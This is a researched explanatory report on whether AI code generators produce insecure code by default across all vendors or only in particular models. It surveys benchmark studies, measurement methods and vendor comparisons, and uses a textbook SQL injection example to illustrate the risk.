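# Is insecure code a default of all AI code generators, or a flaw of particular models?

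## What does it mean to say that AI writes insecure code by default?

AI code generators are language models that turn a plain-language request or a half-finished file into program code. Since 2021, researchers have repeatedly found that much of this code works but has security holes, though nobody asked for anything unsafe. One explanation is that insecure code comes with the technology as every company now builds it, so switching vendors helps little. Another is that the flaw belongs to particular models, which developers can fix and buyers can avoid.

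Newer models still write insecure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families, where a family is one developer's successive models, such as GPT or Gemini. Among the newest flagships in the sample, between 13% and 28% of answers worked but failed a security test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. These results give some support to the view that insecure code is a default of all generators, since every flagship produced it, and some to the view that it is a flaw of particular models, since the highest share was more than twice the lowest.

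### How a language model produces code

A language model writes code like any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model uses the request and what it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same request can therefore produce different programs.

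The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, including public source code, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. In post-training, the developer trains it further on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on rewards for results such as code that passes its tests.

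Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, relied almost entirely on this kind of pretraining. OpenAI took its general model GPT-3 and trained it further on code from GitHub. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that such a model returns the most likely continuation of the text before it, which is not necessarily the most secure or the best by any other measure. Post-training changes which continuations are likely, but whether it favours secure ones depends on what the developer chose to reward.

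### One request, two answers

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that looks up a user by name in a database. This is a security-neutral prompt, a coding request that neither asks for secure code nor asks for insecure code. One plausible answer builds the database query by joining strings:

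```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Another uses a parameterised query, with a question mark where the name belongs:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

An ordinary test puts two users in the table, Alice and Bob, and checks that the function returns Alice's row for "Alice" and nothing for "Carol". Both versions pass. Now a visitor types `tom' OR '1'='1` into the search box. The first version pastes this text into the query, and the database receives:

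```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' OR '1'='1'
```

The apostrophe after "tom" closes the quotation early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the function returns the whole table. The second version returns no rows because it sends the command and the name to the database separately. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, uses nearly the same input and explains that the database then looks for a user whose name is that entire string.

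Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database queries. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *CWE-89* gives a more damaging input for the same kind of query, which closes the statement and adds a command to delete the table's contents. This works on database servers that accept several commands at once. According to the entry, attackers compromised a large number of web servers in 2008 with a single string that worked against many different programs. This is one reason to ask whether many code generators make the same mistake, as well as how often each one makes it.

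The safe version is no longer than the unsafe one, and it isn't obscure. The manual for Python's built-in database module, as revised in *Improve sqlite3 injection attack example* (2022), marks the query built by joining strings with the comment "Never do this -- insecure!" and recommends placeholders instead.

A more careful tester might have caught the flaw by accident, because the harmless surname O'Reilly also contains an apostrophe and breaks the joined query too. Other vulnerabilities cause no errors in normal use. When Pearce and colleagues had Copilot write sign-up code, it frequently stored passwords with MD5, a scrambling method long too weak for that purpose. Every user of such a site can register and log in normally, so no test of the login page will reveal the weakness, which matters only once someone steals the stored passwords.

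### A claim about rates

AI writes insecure code by default if it produces vulnerable code at a substantial rate when prompts ask for neither secure nor insecure code. Unlike threats such as poisoned training data, this does not require an attacker to tamper with the model or the prompt. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of security in AI-driven programming, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) put it more categorically: unless developers state security constraints, "generated code defaults to the insecure option."

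The claim that AI writes insecure code by default is false if it means that every output is insecure. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot a half-written web application and had it complete a function that deletes an email address from a subscription table, a task similar to the lookup above. Of its 25 suggestions, 6 were open to SQL injection. If a model's true rate of insecure answers to a prompt is 24%, a developer who asks once has about a three in four chance of getting a safe answer, and one who asks five times has about a one in four chance of getting five safe answers. A screenshot of one secure function therefore doesn't rule out a substantial rate of insecure code. Even 25 safe answers in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 11%, and it takes 100 to lower that bound to 3%.

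"Substantial" has no natural threshold, and even a small rate of insecure code can matter. An application with fifty security-relevant functions, each with an independent 2% chance of a vulnerability, has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. The rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it. A model asked only to sort lists would have a rate near zero, because sorting a list offers few chances to introduce a vulnerability, but that result would not show what the model does by default when security matters.

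### The Copilot study of 2021

The study by Pearce and colleagues was the first systematic measurement of this kind. They wrote 89 short, incomplete programs and asked Copilot, then in technical preview, for up to 25 completions of each. Most of these prompts were based on 18 of the 25 types of weakness that MITRE ranked as most dangerous that year, 17 were variations on the subscription-table prompt, and 18 were for hardware designs. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, as were 39% of the suggestions that Copilot ranked highest.

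That 40% became the best-known number in the field, but it applies to risky tasks rather than to code in general, because the researchers built each scenario so that a naive working answer could contain the weakness in question. They looked for one weakness per scenario, with a scanning tool or by eye, and did not check whether the programs worked. Not all the prompts were neutral about security. One variant of the subscription prompt opened with the words "in a secure manner", and 10 of its 25 completions were still vulnerable.

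The rate also varied widely with the task and the surrounding code. Path traversal, where a crafted file name reaches files outside the permitted folder, appeared in 60% of the relevant completions. Cross-site scripting, where a visitor's input runs as code in someone else's browser, appeared in 19%. None of 18 completions was vulnerable when the subscription file already contained another database function written safely, but 17 of 18 were when that function was unsafe. Smaller changes, such as misspelled comments or a different author's name, also shifted the count, but each prompt had only about two dozen completions, so those shifts could easily be noise.

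The study could not show whether the fault lay in Codex or in the way all code generators are made. It examined one product, built on one line of models, and a 40% rate would be expected in either case. Pearce and colleagues suspected the public code in the training data, reasoning that Copilot would reproduce the bugs that appeared there most often, but they left open how secure that code was. Testing a second model trained on much the same code could have supported or weakened their suspicion, but in 2021 they considered Copilot the largest and most capable model of its type available.

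### Four claims inside "it is systemic"

A systemic failure appears across independently built models because of causes they share. A model-specific failure appears in one model, version or family because of how that one was built. Both definitions include a pattern and a cause, but people who use these terms often have evidence only for the pattern. For example, Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, calls vulnerabilities "a systematic failure mode of AI-assisted code generation". Of the three studies he cites just before that sentence, one reports vulnerability rates across several models, one examines only OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one shows how security varies with programming language and library. Together they make a fair case that the problem is widespread, but they are much weaker evidence that it has one source.

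"It is systemic" bundles four claims, any of which can be true while another is false:

1. Every current model writes vulnerable code at a substantial rate when the prompt is security-neutral.
2. Different models make the same mistakes.
3. The mistakes have a shared cause.
4. New versions do not remove them.

The claim about every model is the easiest to refute, because one current model with a near-zero rate of insecure code would be enough. That rate would have to hold across many tasks and types of weakness, with enough samples to rule out luck. The code would also have to work, since, as Santos de Moura and colleagues note, a program that does nothing avoids every vulnerability. If such a model existed, insecure code could still be common, even typical, but current methods of building models would not make it unavoidable.

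Two models can produce vulnerable code at similar rates while making different mistakes. If each failed on 30% of tasks and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same task about 9% of the time. An overlap no larger than that would be evidence against common mistakes, as would a weakness that one model family has overcome and another has not. Santos de Moura and colleagues found evidence for and against common mistakes. Nearly every model in their study wrote code that allowed log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. On cross-site scripting, OpenAI's newest flagship had a vulnerability rate of zero, while Alibaba's Qwen models stayed at the maximum. Whether models share mistakes may well depend on the weakness, and an average over all weaknesses would hide those differences.

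A shared cause is harder to establish, because the generated code doesn't show why it is insecure. The two usual explanations are that models are pretrained on the same body of public code and that requests don't mention security. The first would be less plausible if a model pretrained on code cleared of some weakness still produced that weakness as often as a model trained on the original code. The second would be less plausible if stating the security requirement plainly made no difference. Evidence that the same flaw came from pretraining in one model and from a badly chosen reward in another would count against any single-cause explanation.

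Santos de Moura and colleagues take the uniformity of log injection across model families as a sign of a blind spot that goes beyond any one vendor's methods. The inference is reasonable, but shared mistakes don't prove a shared origin. The researchers also found that code from the newest flagship models of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had become more prone to one kind of overload attack, because all three had begun to write programs that treat a user's search text as a pattern-matching instruction. This explains why the programs are vulnerable, but not why three companies' models adopted the same construction, which a claim of a shared cause would need to explain.

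The claim that insecure code persists across new versions can mean that new versions do not help, or that they do not eliminate the problem. A steady fall in the rate of insecure code from version to version would refute the first claim but not the second. Santos de Moura and colleagues found roughly this pattern. In all seven model families, the newest flagship produced more code that both worked and passed the security test than the oldest did, but the insecure share did not disappear in any family. To refute the second claim, a family would have to bring its rate close to zero and keep it there. Improvements can be lost between versions, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro almost eliminated eval injection, in which a program runs a visitor's input as code, but the flaw returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

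## How is the security of generated code measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

To measure how often a model writes insecure code, a tester has to decide whether each program has a vulnerability. Experts can read a few hundred programs by hand, but not the 380,800 that Santos de Moura and colleagues collected, so most testers automate the decision. Static analysis searches the source code for known insecure patterns without running it. A dynamic security test runs the code on an attack input and checks whether the attack works. The choice of method can change the measured rate by tens of percentage points.

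### Static analysis

Researchers who scan generated code mostly use CodeQL, a static analyser from GitHub. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL first turns the source code into a database that includes how data flows through the program. The tester then runs queries on that database, each written to find a particular weakness. A query for SQL injection looks for a path from untrusted input to a database command. In the joined-string version of `find_user`, the visitor's text passes through `name` into `query` and then into `db.execute`. CodeQL can report that path, which doesn't exist in the parameterised version.

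This works only if the analyser has some reason to treat `name` as untrusted. Many benchmarks ask for a single function without the web page that would call it. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) show a function that runs whatever backup script its caller names. CodeQL did not flag it, and they count this as a missed command injection. But the task was to run the script provided, so one could fairly argue that the caller is responsible for the risk. Even the hand-made labels that researchers use to grade detectors involve judgements like this.

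Missing checks are even harder to detect. Analysers are good at flagging dangerous code that is present, but *SPLASH* (2026) points out that an absent check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. For example, a function that deletes an account without checking who sent the request looks like ordinary code. Analysers also miss flaws that depend on particular values or on the path taken through the program, and they raise false alarms when a rule defines a risky pattern too broadly. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) lists both kinds of error for CodeQL, but uses it anyway because it can apply the same rules to a very large number of programs.

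Recall and precision measure a detector's errors. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Low recall makes models look safer than they are, and low precision makes them look less safe than they are.

Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, had Copilot complete 130 Python prompts, each built around one weakness. They checked the results by hand and found the targeted weakness in 96 programs, or 73.84%. CodeQL flagged it in 24, or 18.46%, and Bandit, a scanner for Python, in 14. Even if every CodeQL flag was right, it caught only 25% of the cases found by hand. The comparison is slightly unfair to the scanners, because an alarm counted only if its CWE number matched the prompt's. But 36 of the prompts came from examples in CodeQL's own documentation, which should have helped it.

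Meta's detector did much better on Meta's own test. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) wrote 189 rules covering 50 CWEs in eight programming languages, then labelled 50 model answers per language by hand. Measured against those labels, the detector had 96% precision and 79% recall. It flagged 30% of answers on average, so correcting for its errors puts the true rate of insecure answers at roughly 36% (30% × 0.96 / 0.79).

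However, Bhatt and colleagues had used the same detector to select the tasks. They ran it over open-source code and built a prompt from each insecure line it found, using either the ten lines before that line or an instruction that a language model wrote to describe the code. Flaws not covered by any of the detector's 189 rules could not lead to a task, so the 79% probably overstates how much insecure code it would catch elsewhere.

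Different analysers can give very different results for the same programs. Dai and colleagues scanned the same GPT-4o answers with three analysers. CodeQL rated 99% of the answers secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%. They then checked a sample of another model's code by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs, of which CodeQL had caught 2, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Language models used as judges made the opposite error, flagging safe code as vulnerable. Llama 3.3 flagged all 21 vulnerable programs but also all 21 safe ones.

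Static analysers can also produce many false alarms. Cankurt (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, ran five of them on 534 programs from six models and reviewed all 1,173 findings. Cankurt judged only 175 to be real, meaning that someone could exploit the flaw in a realistic deployment. For 137 of those 175, only one tool had caught the flaw, so dropping any tool would probably have lowered the final rate. There is also no agreed way to tell which analyser is best. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, found that nearly all had been evaluated on custom benchmarks, and that only 11.8% were claimed to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability.

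A newer approach adds mathematical proof. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) searched for suspicious patterns and then used a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula. For example, the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers start again from zero at 2^32. If n is 2^30 + 1, the product is 4, so the program reserves four bytes and may then write more than a billion integers into them. When the solver finds such an n, Blain and Noiseux call the flaw proven. Established analysers caught only 2 of the 90 flaws proven in their pilot, and caught those two only because the same programs also called another dangerous function.

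The proof shows that some n breaks the arithmetic, but not that an attacker can supply that n. On most current computers, memory sizes are 64-bit numbers, and the same expression would just produce a request for about four gigabytes. So some of the 88 misses may be disagreements about what counts as a vulnerability. Blain and Noiseux did run attacks on seven selected flaws. Six worked, and a recent version of Python blocked the seventh.

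### Dynamic security tests and CWEval

A dynamic test of `find_user` would call it with the injection input on a table of users and fail any version that returned a row. The result would not depend on how the function builds its query, so the test would not miss a flaw just because the construction was unfamiliar. False alarms should also be rarer, because a program fails the test only if the attack succeeds.

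The main limit is that the test covers only the attacks its writer thought of. A function that passes might still be vulnerable to a different input or contain a different vulnerability. A pass therefore means only that the test found no targeted vulnerability, not that the code is secure. Dynamic tests also need code that runs, and for every task someone has to design an attack and a way to tell whether it succeeded.

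Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval, a dynamic benchmark of 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For each task, the model receives part of a source file containing a function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. The model then writes the function's body. Each task involves an operation that matters for security, but the prompt does not mention security. One test checks whether the function works, and a second runs it on an input designed to trigger the weakness. Every task comes with two reference solutions, one that works but fails the second test and one that passes both, so a safe answer exists.

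The functional test matters because deleting code is an easy way to make a program look secure. Dai and colleagues examined four published techniques for making models write safer code. With the open model DeepSeek-Coder, one of them, PromSec, turned 63 working but insecure programs into secure but broken ones. In 92% of those cases, it removed the code that contained the vulnerability. A static scan alone would have scored each of these changes as an improvement.

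Security tests that never run the code don't check whether it works. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report from the security consultancy IOActive, graded answers to 730 prompts with 72 automated detectors but gave no error rate for the detectors. StarCoder2, a small open model, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It may write safer code, but it may also write less code or code that doesn't work, and the scores don't show which.

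CWEval tests several CWEs with only one or two tasks each, so a result for one of those weaknesses may reflect a single function. Its prompts can also push a model towards insecure code without mentioning security. In the Python task on loading untrusted data, for example, the prompt imports an unsafe loader. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that most answers used it, and that 80% of working answers for this weakness were insecure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none of the working answers were insecure, so the 80% figure partly reflects the prompt.

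### From test results to scores

The metrics are calculated from three counts for each task. Let n be the number of samples drawn from the model, p the number that work, and b the number that both work and pass the security test. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n.

```
func@k      =  average over tasks of  1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)
func-sec@k  =  average over tasks of  1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)
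gap at k    =  func@k − func-sec@k
CVR         =  (p − b) / p
```

The fraction in the first line is the chance that k samples picked at random all fail to work. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. The second line gives the chance that at least one sample both works and is secure. The functionality-security gap is the difference between these two chances. The conditional vulnerability rate (CVR) is the share of working samples that are insecure, with p and b each summed over all the tasks.

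Suppose a model answers one task 100 times, and 94 answers work, of which 66 are also secure. Then func@1 is 0.94 and func-sec@1 is 0.66, a gap of 0.28. The conditional vulnerability rate is 28/94, or about 0.30. The gap is the share of all attempts that work but are insecure, while the conditional rate is the share of working answers that are insecure. A weaker model with 50 working answers, 22 of them secure, would have the same gap but a conditional rate of 0.56, and a model whose code never worked would have a gap of zero.

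Real results show the same effect. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94 while the gap stayed near 0.3, but the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 44% to 30%. This conditional rate shows a good deal of progress where the gap shows almost none.

The number of attempts matters even more. A second model might also produce 94 working answers in 100 samples, only 2 of them secure. If someone draws 50 of those samples, the chance of missing both secure answers is (50 × 49) / (100 × 99), or about 0.25, so the model's func-sec@50 is about 0.75.

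| Measure | 66 secure samples in 100 | 2 secure samples in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| func-sec@1 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Gap at one attempt | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| func-sec@50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Gap at 50 attempts | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 0.30 | 0.98 |

A developer who accepts this second model's first answer gets secure code one time in fifty. The score of 0.75 shows only that the model can produce a secure answer. To benefit, the developer would have to generate 50 programs and recognise the safe one, so results for a single attempt are the relevant measure of insecure defaults. The number of attempts also affects published conclusions. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Google's newest flagship had a significantly narrower gap than its oldest at 50 attempts, but not at one.

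### Why published rates run from 25% to over 70%

Reported vulnerability rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how the tests work. Cankurt reports that 25.1% of programs were vulnerable, while Siddiq and Santos report 73.84%. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite one study that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of 331,000 C programs and another that found exploitable vulnerabilities in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites.

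The choice of tasks probably affects the figures most. SecurityEval has the riskiest tasks, since every prompt has a known insecure answer. Ordinary coding benchmarks are at the other extreme, and Dai and colleagues note that their tasks are often so simple that nearly 100% of answers count as secure. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,696 AI-written files from public GitHub projects and got at least one finding in 46.4% of them. Some findings are warnings that only call for review, so 46.4% is not a vulnerability rate. It is also a rate per file, and these files averaged about 160 lines, so each had more room for a flaw than a short function does.

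The mix of weaknesses tested can change the average vulnerability rate substantially, even with the same models and detector. Blain and Noiseux used 100 prompts in each of five categories and found vulnerability rates of 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. Their overall rate of 55.8% is the plain average of these five. It would be 48% without integer arithmetic, and about 42% without memory allocation as well.

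Changing both the tasks and the detectors can reverse a finding, such as how C ranks against other languages. Flood reports that only 18.5% of C programs were vulnerable, the second-lowest rate among 27 languages and file formats. On CWEval, C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate of the five languages for 27 of 32 models.

Most of these tests also look at functions or snippets in isolation, which can make the measured rate of flaws too high or too low. They may count a flaw that a web framework would neutralise, and they miss flaws in how two safe pieces fit together. Testers classify uncertain cases differently. Cankurt counted borderline cases as safe, including missing checks that a framework might supply, which helps to explain the low figure.

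Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test tasks, could also distort the figures. CWEval is older than most of the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, and they accept that contamination could exaggerate the improvement of newer versions. It is a poor explanation for weaknesses that remain in nearly every model, since memorised safe solutions should have removed those too. With SecurityEval, contamination could instead make models look less secure, because the published dataset includes an insecure answer to each prompt.

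Averages also shift when testers change the set of models. The pilot by Blain and Noiseux tested five models on 50 prompts and gave a mean of 64.8%. Their full study tested seven models on 500 prompts, with one Claude model replaced by another, and its mean was nine points lower. That drop doesn't show whether AI-written code became safer.

### Testers with something to sell

Several of these testers have a commercial interest in the result. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and their detector, COBALT, produced the 55.8% figure. IOActive sells security consulting, and its report, by Flood, ends by recommending expert security review. Cankurt writes for a site that reviews security tools. Model developers have interests too. Meta, for example, tested its own Llama models with its own detector.

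This is a good reason to doubt the parts of a study that leave room for choice: which tasks it includes, what it counts as a vulnerability, which average it emphasizes, and what it recommends readers buy or do next. Blain and Noiseux's claim that only formal verification can establish whether common flaws are exploitable deserves particular caution, because formal verification is their own method and dynamic tests are an obvious alternative.

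A scanner company's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt a high average rate than to doubt that the vulnerabilities exist. University researchers who have no scanner to sell also find them, and anyone can rerun an attack on a published program. Cankurt released the prompts, answers and classifications, and adopted a rule that lowered the rate. A scanner company also has no obvious reason to make one model look worse than another, because its product is easiest to sell if they all look bad. A study's average may therefore be too high even if its ranking of the models is fair.

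### Which comparisons are sound

Comparing models within one test is usually sound, because they are given the same tasks and checked with the same detector. Siddiq and Santos also tested an open model, InCoder. CodeQL, Bandit and the manual review all found vulnerabilities in more of Copilot's programs than InCoder's, even though their rates for Copilot ranged from 11% to 74%. A detector that misses most flaws can still rank two models correctly if it misses them equally often in both.

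That condition can fail if a model writes its flaws in a style no rule covers. The model then looks more secure than it is, and different scanners may rank the models differently. On one dataset, Dai and colleagues found that PromSec made two models' code less secure according to the scanner Bearer but more secure according to another scanner, Bandit. Dynamic tests are less prone to this problem because they check what the program does.

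Small differences within a test may also be noise. When Flood ran the same prompts five times at a higher randomness setting, a model's overall score varied by 6.65 percentage points on average, and 13.8% of individual tests flipped between fully secure and fully vulnerable. In Cankurt's study, the best model produced 17 vulnerable programs out of 89 and the worst produced 26. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally secure models more than 10% of the time. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 samples per task, which removes most of this sampling noise but not the uncertainty from having only 119 tasks.

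Comparing rates from different tests is unsound. Cankurt sets the 2026 figure of 25.1% beside the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot in 2021. Models may have become safer, but the two studies used different tasks, languages, detectors and rules for doubtful cases, and any of these could account for the 15-point difference. Measuring the change would require giving the old and new models the same tasks and grading the answers in the same way.

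## Do models from every vendor do it?

The best evidence comes from tests that gave several vendors' models the same tasks and graded the answers in the same way. In each of the tests below, every model wrote vulnerable code at a rate well above zero. The gap between the best and worst models within a single test ranged from 7 to 17 percentage points.

### Snippets graded by scanners

The broadest comparison is the one Flood ran for IOActive in April 2026. It covers 27 configurations: 23 models queried directly, plus the coding applications Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex app, the last with and without an add-on for writing secure code. Each configuration answered 730 prompts across 27 languages, producing 19,710 samples in total. No prompt used security terms. An answer earned two points if its protections were adequate, one if they were incomplete and none if it contained an exploitable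 vulnerability. A configuration's score is the share of possible points it earned.

Scores averaged 59.8% and ranged from 54.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 83.8% for the Codex app with the security add-on. This range exaggerates the differences between vendors. The top score isn't a default, because it depended on the add-on, and applications like Codex also surround the model with their own instructions and tools. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when Flood queried it directly, but 78.7%, the second-highest score, in the Codex app without the add-on. That gain is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the 23 bare models, which scored between 54.1% and 62.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 also improved inside an application, from 55.9% to 63.4% in Claude Code.

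The bare models gave between 241 and 290 vulnerable answers out of 730, or 33% to 40%. The Codex app without the add-on gave 125, or 17%. Some of the small differences among the bare models are probably noise, because Flood's scores varied between repeated runs. The 27 configurations also represent fewer than 27 independent developers, because 12 of them are OpenAI models or run on one.

Cankurt's February 2026 test for the review site AppSec Santa is smaller but covers vendors more evenly, with one model from each of six companies. Each model answered 89 prompts once, in Python or JavaScript. One prompt asked for a chat feature that fetches any web address a user submits and returns a preview of the page. A naive version works, but it also lets an outsider make the server fetch pages from inside the company's private network.

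Overall, 25.1% of the programs were vulnerable, but the rate ranged from 19.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell in between, at 21.3% and 22.5%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate because of its Python programs, of which 5 out of 44 were vulnerable. In JavaScript, 12 of its 45 programs were vulnerable, the same number as for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its Python rate was the lowest of any of the six models in either language, but with so few programs, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

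### Code that also has to work

In a study for the research organisation The Weather Report, Ilya Kabanov checked whether the code worked, which neither Flood nor Cankurt did. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Kabanov gave 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One benchmark, CyberSecEval, is Meta's collection of short coding tasks. In the other, SusVibes, a model works inside an open-source project and writes code at a point where the project once had a real vulnerability.

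The four models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but the secure share was 24% to 36%. Lagonsin gives the second range as a share of all answers, while Checkmarx, which funded the study, gives it as a share of working code on its page about the study, *The Weather Report*. Lagonsin also writes that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of working answers contained the targeted flaw, which fits Checkmarx's version better. Under either measure, more than half of every model's working answers were vulnerable.

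Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, initiated and paid for the study. The Weather Report says it kept control of the choice of models and benchmarks, the analysis and the conclusions. Using published benchmarks also limited how far anyone could tailor the tasks to suit the sponsor.

In a newer test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) evaluated models from six developers using 150 real vulnerabilities in existing software. For each one, they removed the code that had contained the flaw, along with varying amounts of the surrounding code, and, without mentioning security, described what the missing code should do. The model then had to write the missing code, working as a coding agent that could read the project and run code. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

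| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks solved securely | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

DeepSeek's model solved far fewer tasks than the others, but its working code was about as secure as that from Alibaba's or Z.ai's models. Kimi K3 was the exception, solving the most tasks and leaving the most vulnerabilities in its code.

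Alibaba's Qwen team supplied the computing power, and several of the researchers work for the company. Its model also helped to write the tests and drafted the task descriptions. Qwen3.8-Max finished third, so there is no obvious sign that this helped it. More importantly, rates on these tasks are likely to be higher than on everyday code. Each task came from code that human developers had once got wrong, and for most of them Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects.

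### Older models

Earlier comparisons also found insecure code from every vendor tested, at higher rates. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, researchers at Carleton University gave 81 Python prompts to each of seven tools: GPT-4o, Claude 3, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon's CodeWhisperer and IBM's watsonx. They found at least one vulnerability in 73% of CodeWhisperer's snippets and in 85% to 90% of those from each of the other tools.

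The Carleton researchers' counting method explains part of those high figures. They searched every snippet for 12 weaknesses rather than only the one its prompt targeted. Their most common finding was a web application that starts in debug mode, a developer setting that can let an attacker run code if it stays on in public use. Many programmers would call that a careless line in a demonstration rather than a broken program. Some prompts also weren't neutral, because those about storing passwords told the model to hash them. GPT-4o checked for half of the weaknesses, including in its own code.

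The largest of the older comparisons, *How Secure Is AI-Generated Code* by Tihanyi and colleagues (2024), found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of 331,000 C programs. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, Tihanyi's team checked the programs mathematically and found only minor differences between the nine models that wrote them. People cite this study more often than any other for the view that the choice of model hardly matters. It supports the claim that the problem was widespread in 2024. It can't settle how current models compare, because all nine models are at least two years old and the study covers only C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make.

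### How far apart the vendors are

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, conclude that insecure code is "a systemic issue, not a platform issue", but their method made similar severity totals across vendors close to guaranteed. They had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini each write three office automation scripts. All nine were vulnerable, and the severity totals for the three products differed by less than 10%. They used Claude Code to find the flaws and told it to list no more than five per script. It produced 45 findings for the nine scripts, so it evidently reached the limit every time, giving each product exactly 15.

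The larger tests show real gaps between models. The table below gives the lowest and highest vulnerability rates in each test, including results for the newest flagship models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested on CWEval. Rates can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

| Test | Models | Vulnerable share of | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | 7 newest flagships | all answers | 13% | 28% | 15 |
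| Cankurt | 6 | all answers | 19% | 29% | 10 |
| Flood | 23 bare models | all answers | 33% | 40% | 7 |
| Checkmarx (Kabanov's study) | 4 | working answers | 64% | 76% | 12 |
| Wu and colleagues | 6 | working answers | 72% | 82% | 10 |
| *Security of LLM-generated Code* | 7 older tools | all answers | 73% | 90% | 17 |

The gap is about two-fifths of the average rate in Cankurt's test, less than a fifth for Flood's bare models, and about an eighth in the test by Wu and colleagues. On hard tasks, then, changing vendor removes only a small part of the vulnerable code.

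The gaps between tools look larger when measured by how much code is safe. In the Carleton test, CodeWhisperer, with 73% of its snippets flawed, wrote 22 clean ones, while four of the other tools, at 90%, wrote 8 each. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 solved 113 tasks securely and Kimi K3 solved 74. Someone choosing a tool would reasonably care about that difference, even though neither tool is safe to use without review.

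The differences also seem to hold across detectors. Flood and Cankurt used different prompts and scanners, but both tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both found GPT-5.2 more secure. In Flood's test, GPT-5.2 gave 242 vulnerable answers and Opus gave 288. In Cankurt's, GPT-5.2 gave 17 and Opus gave 26. If the two models were equally secure, a gap as large as the one in Flood's test would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. OpenAI models also had the lowest rate in the CWEval test. In *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a summer 2026 report from the code-scanning company Veracode, GPT-5.5 had the best result among 11 models, passing 68% of security tests against an average of 56%.

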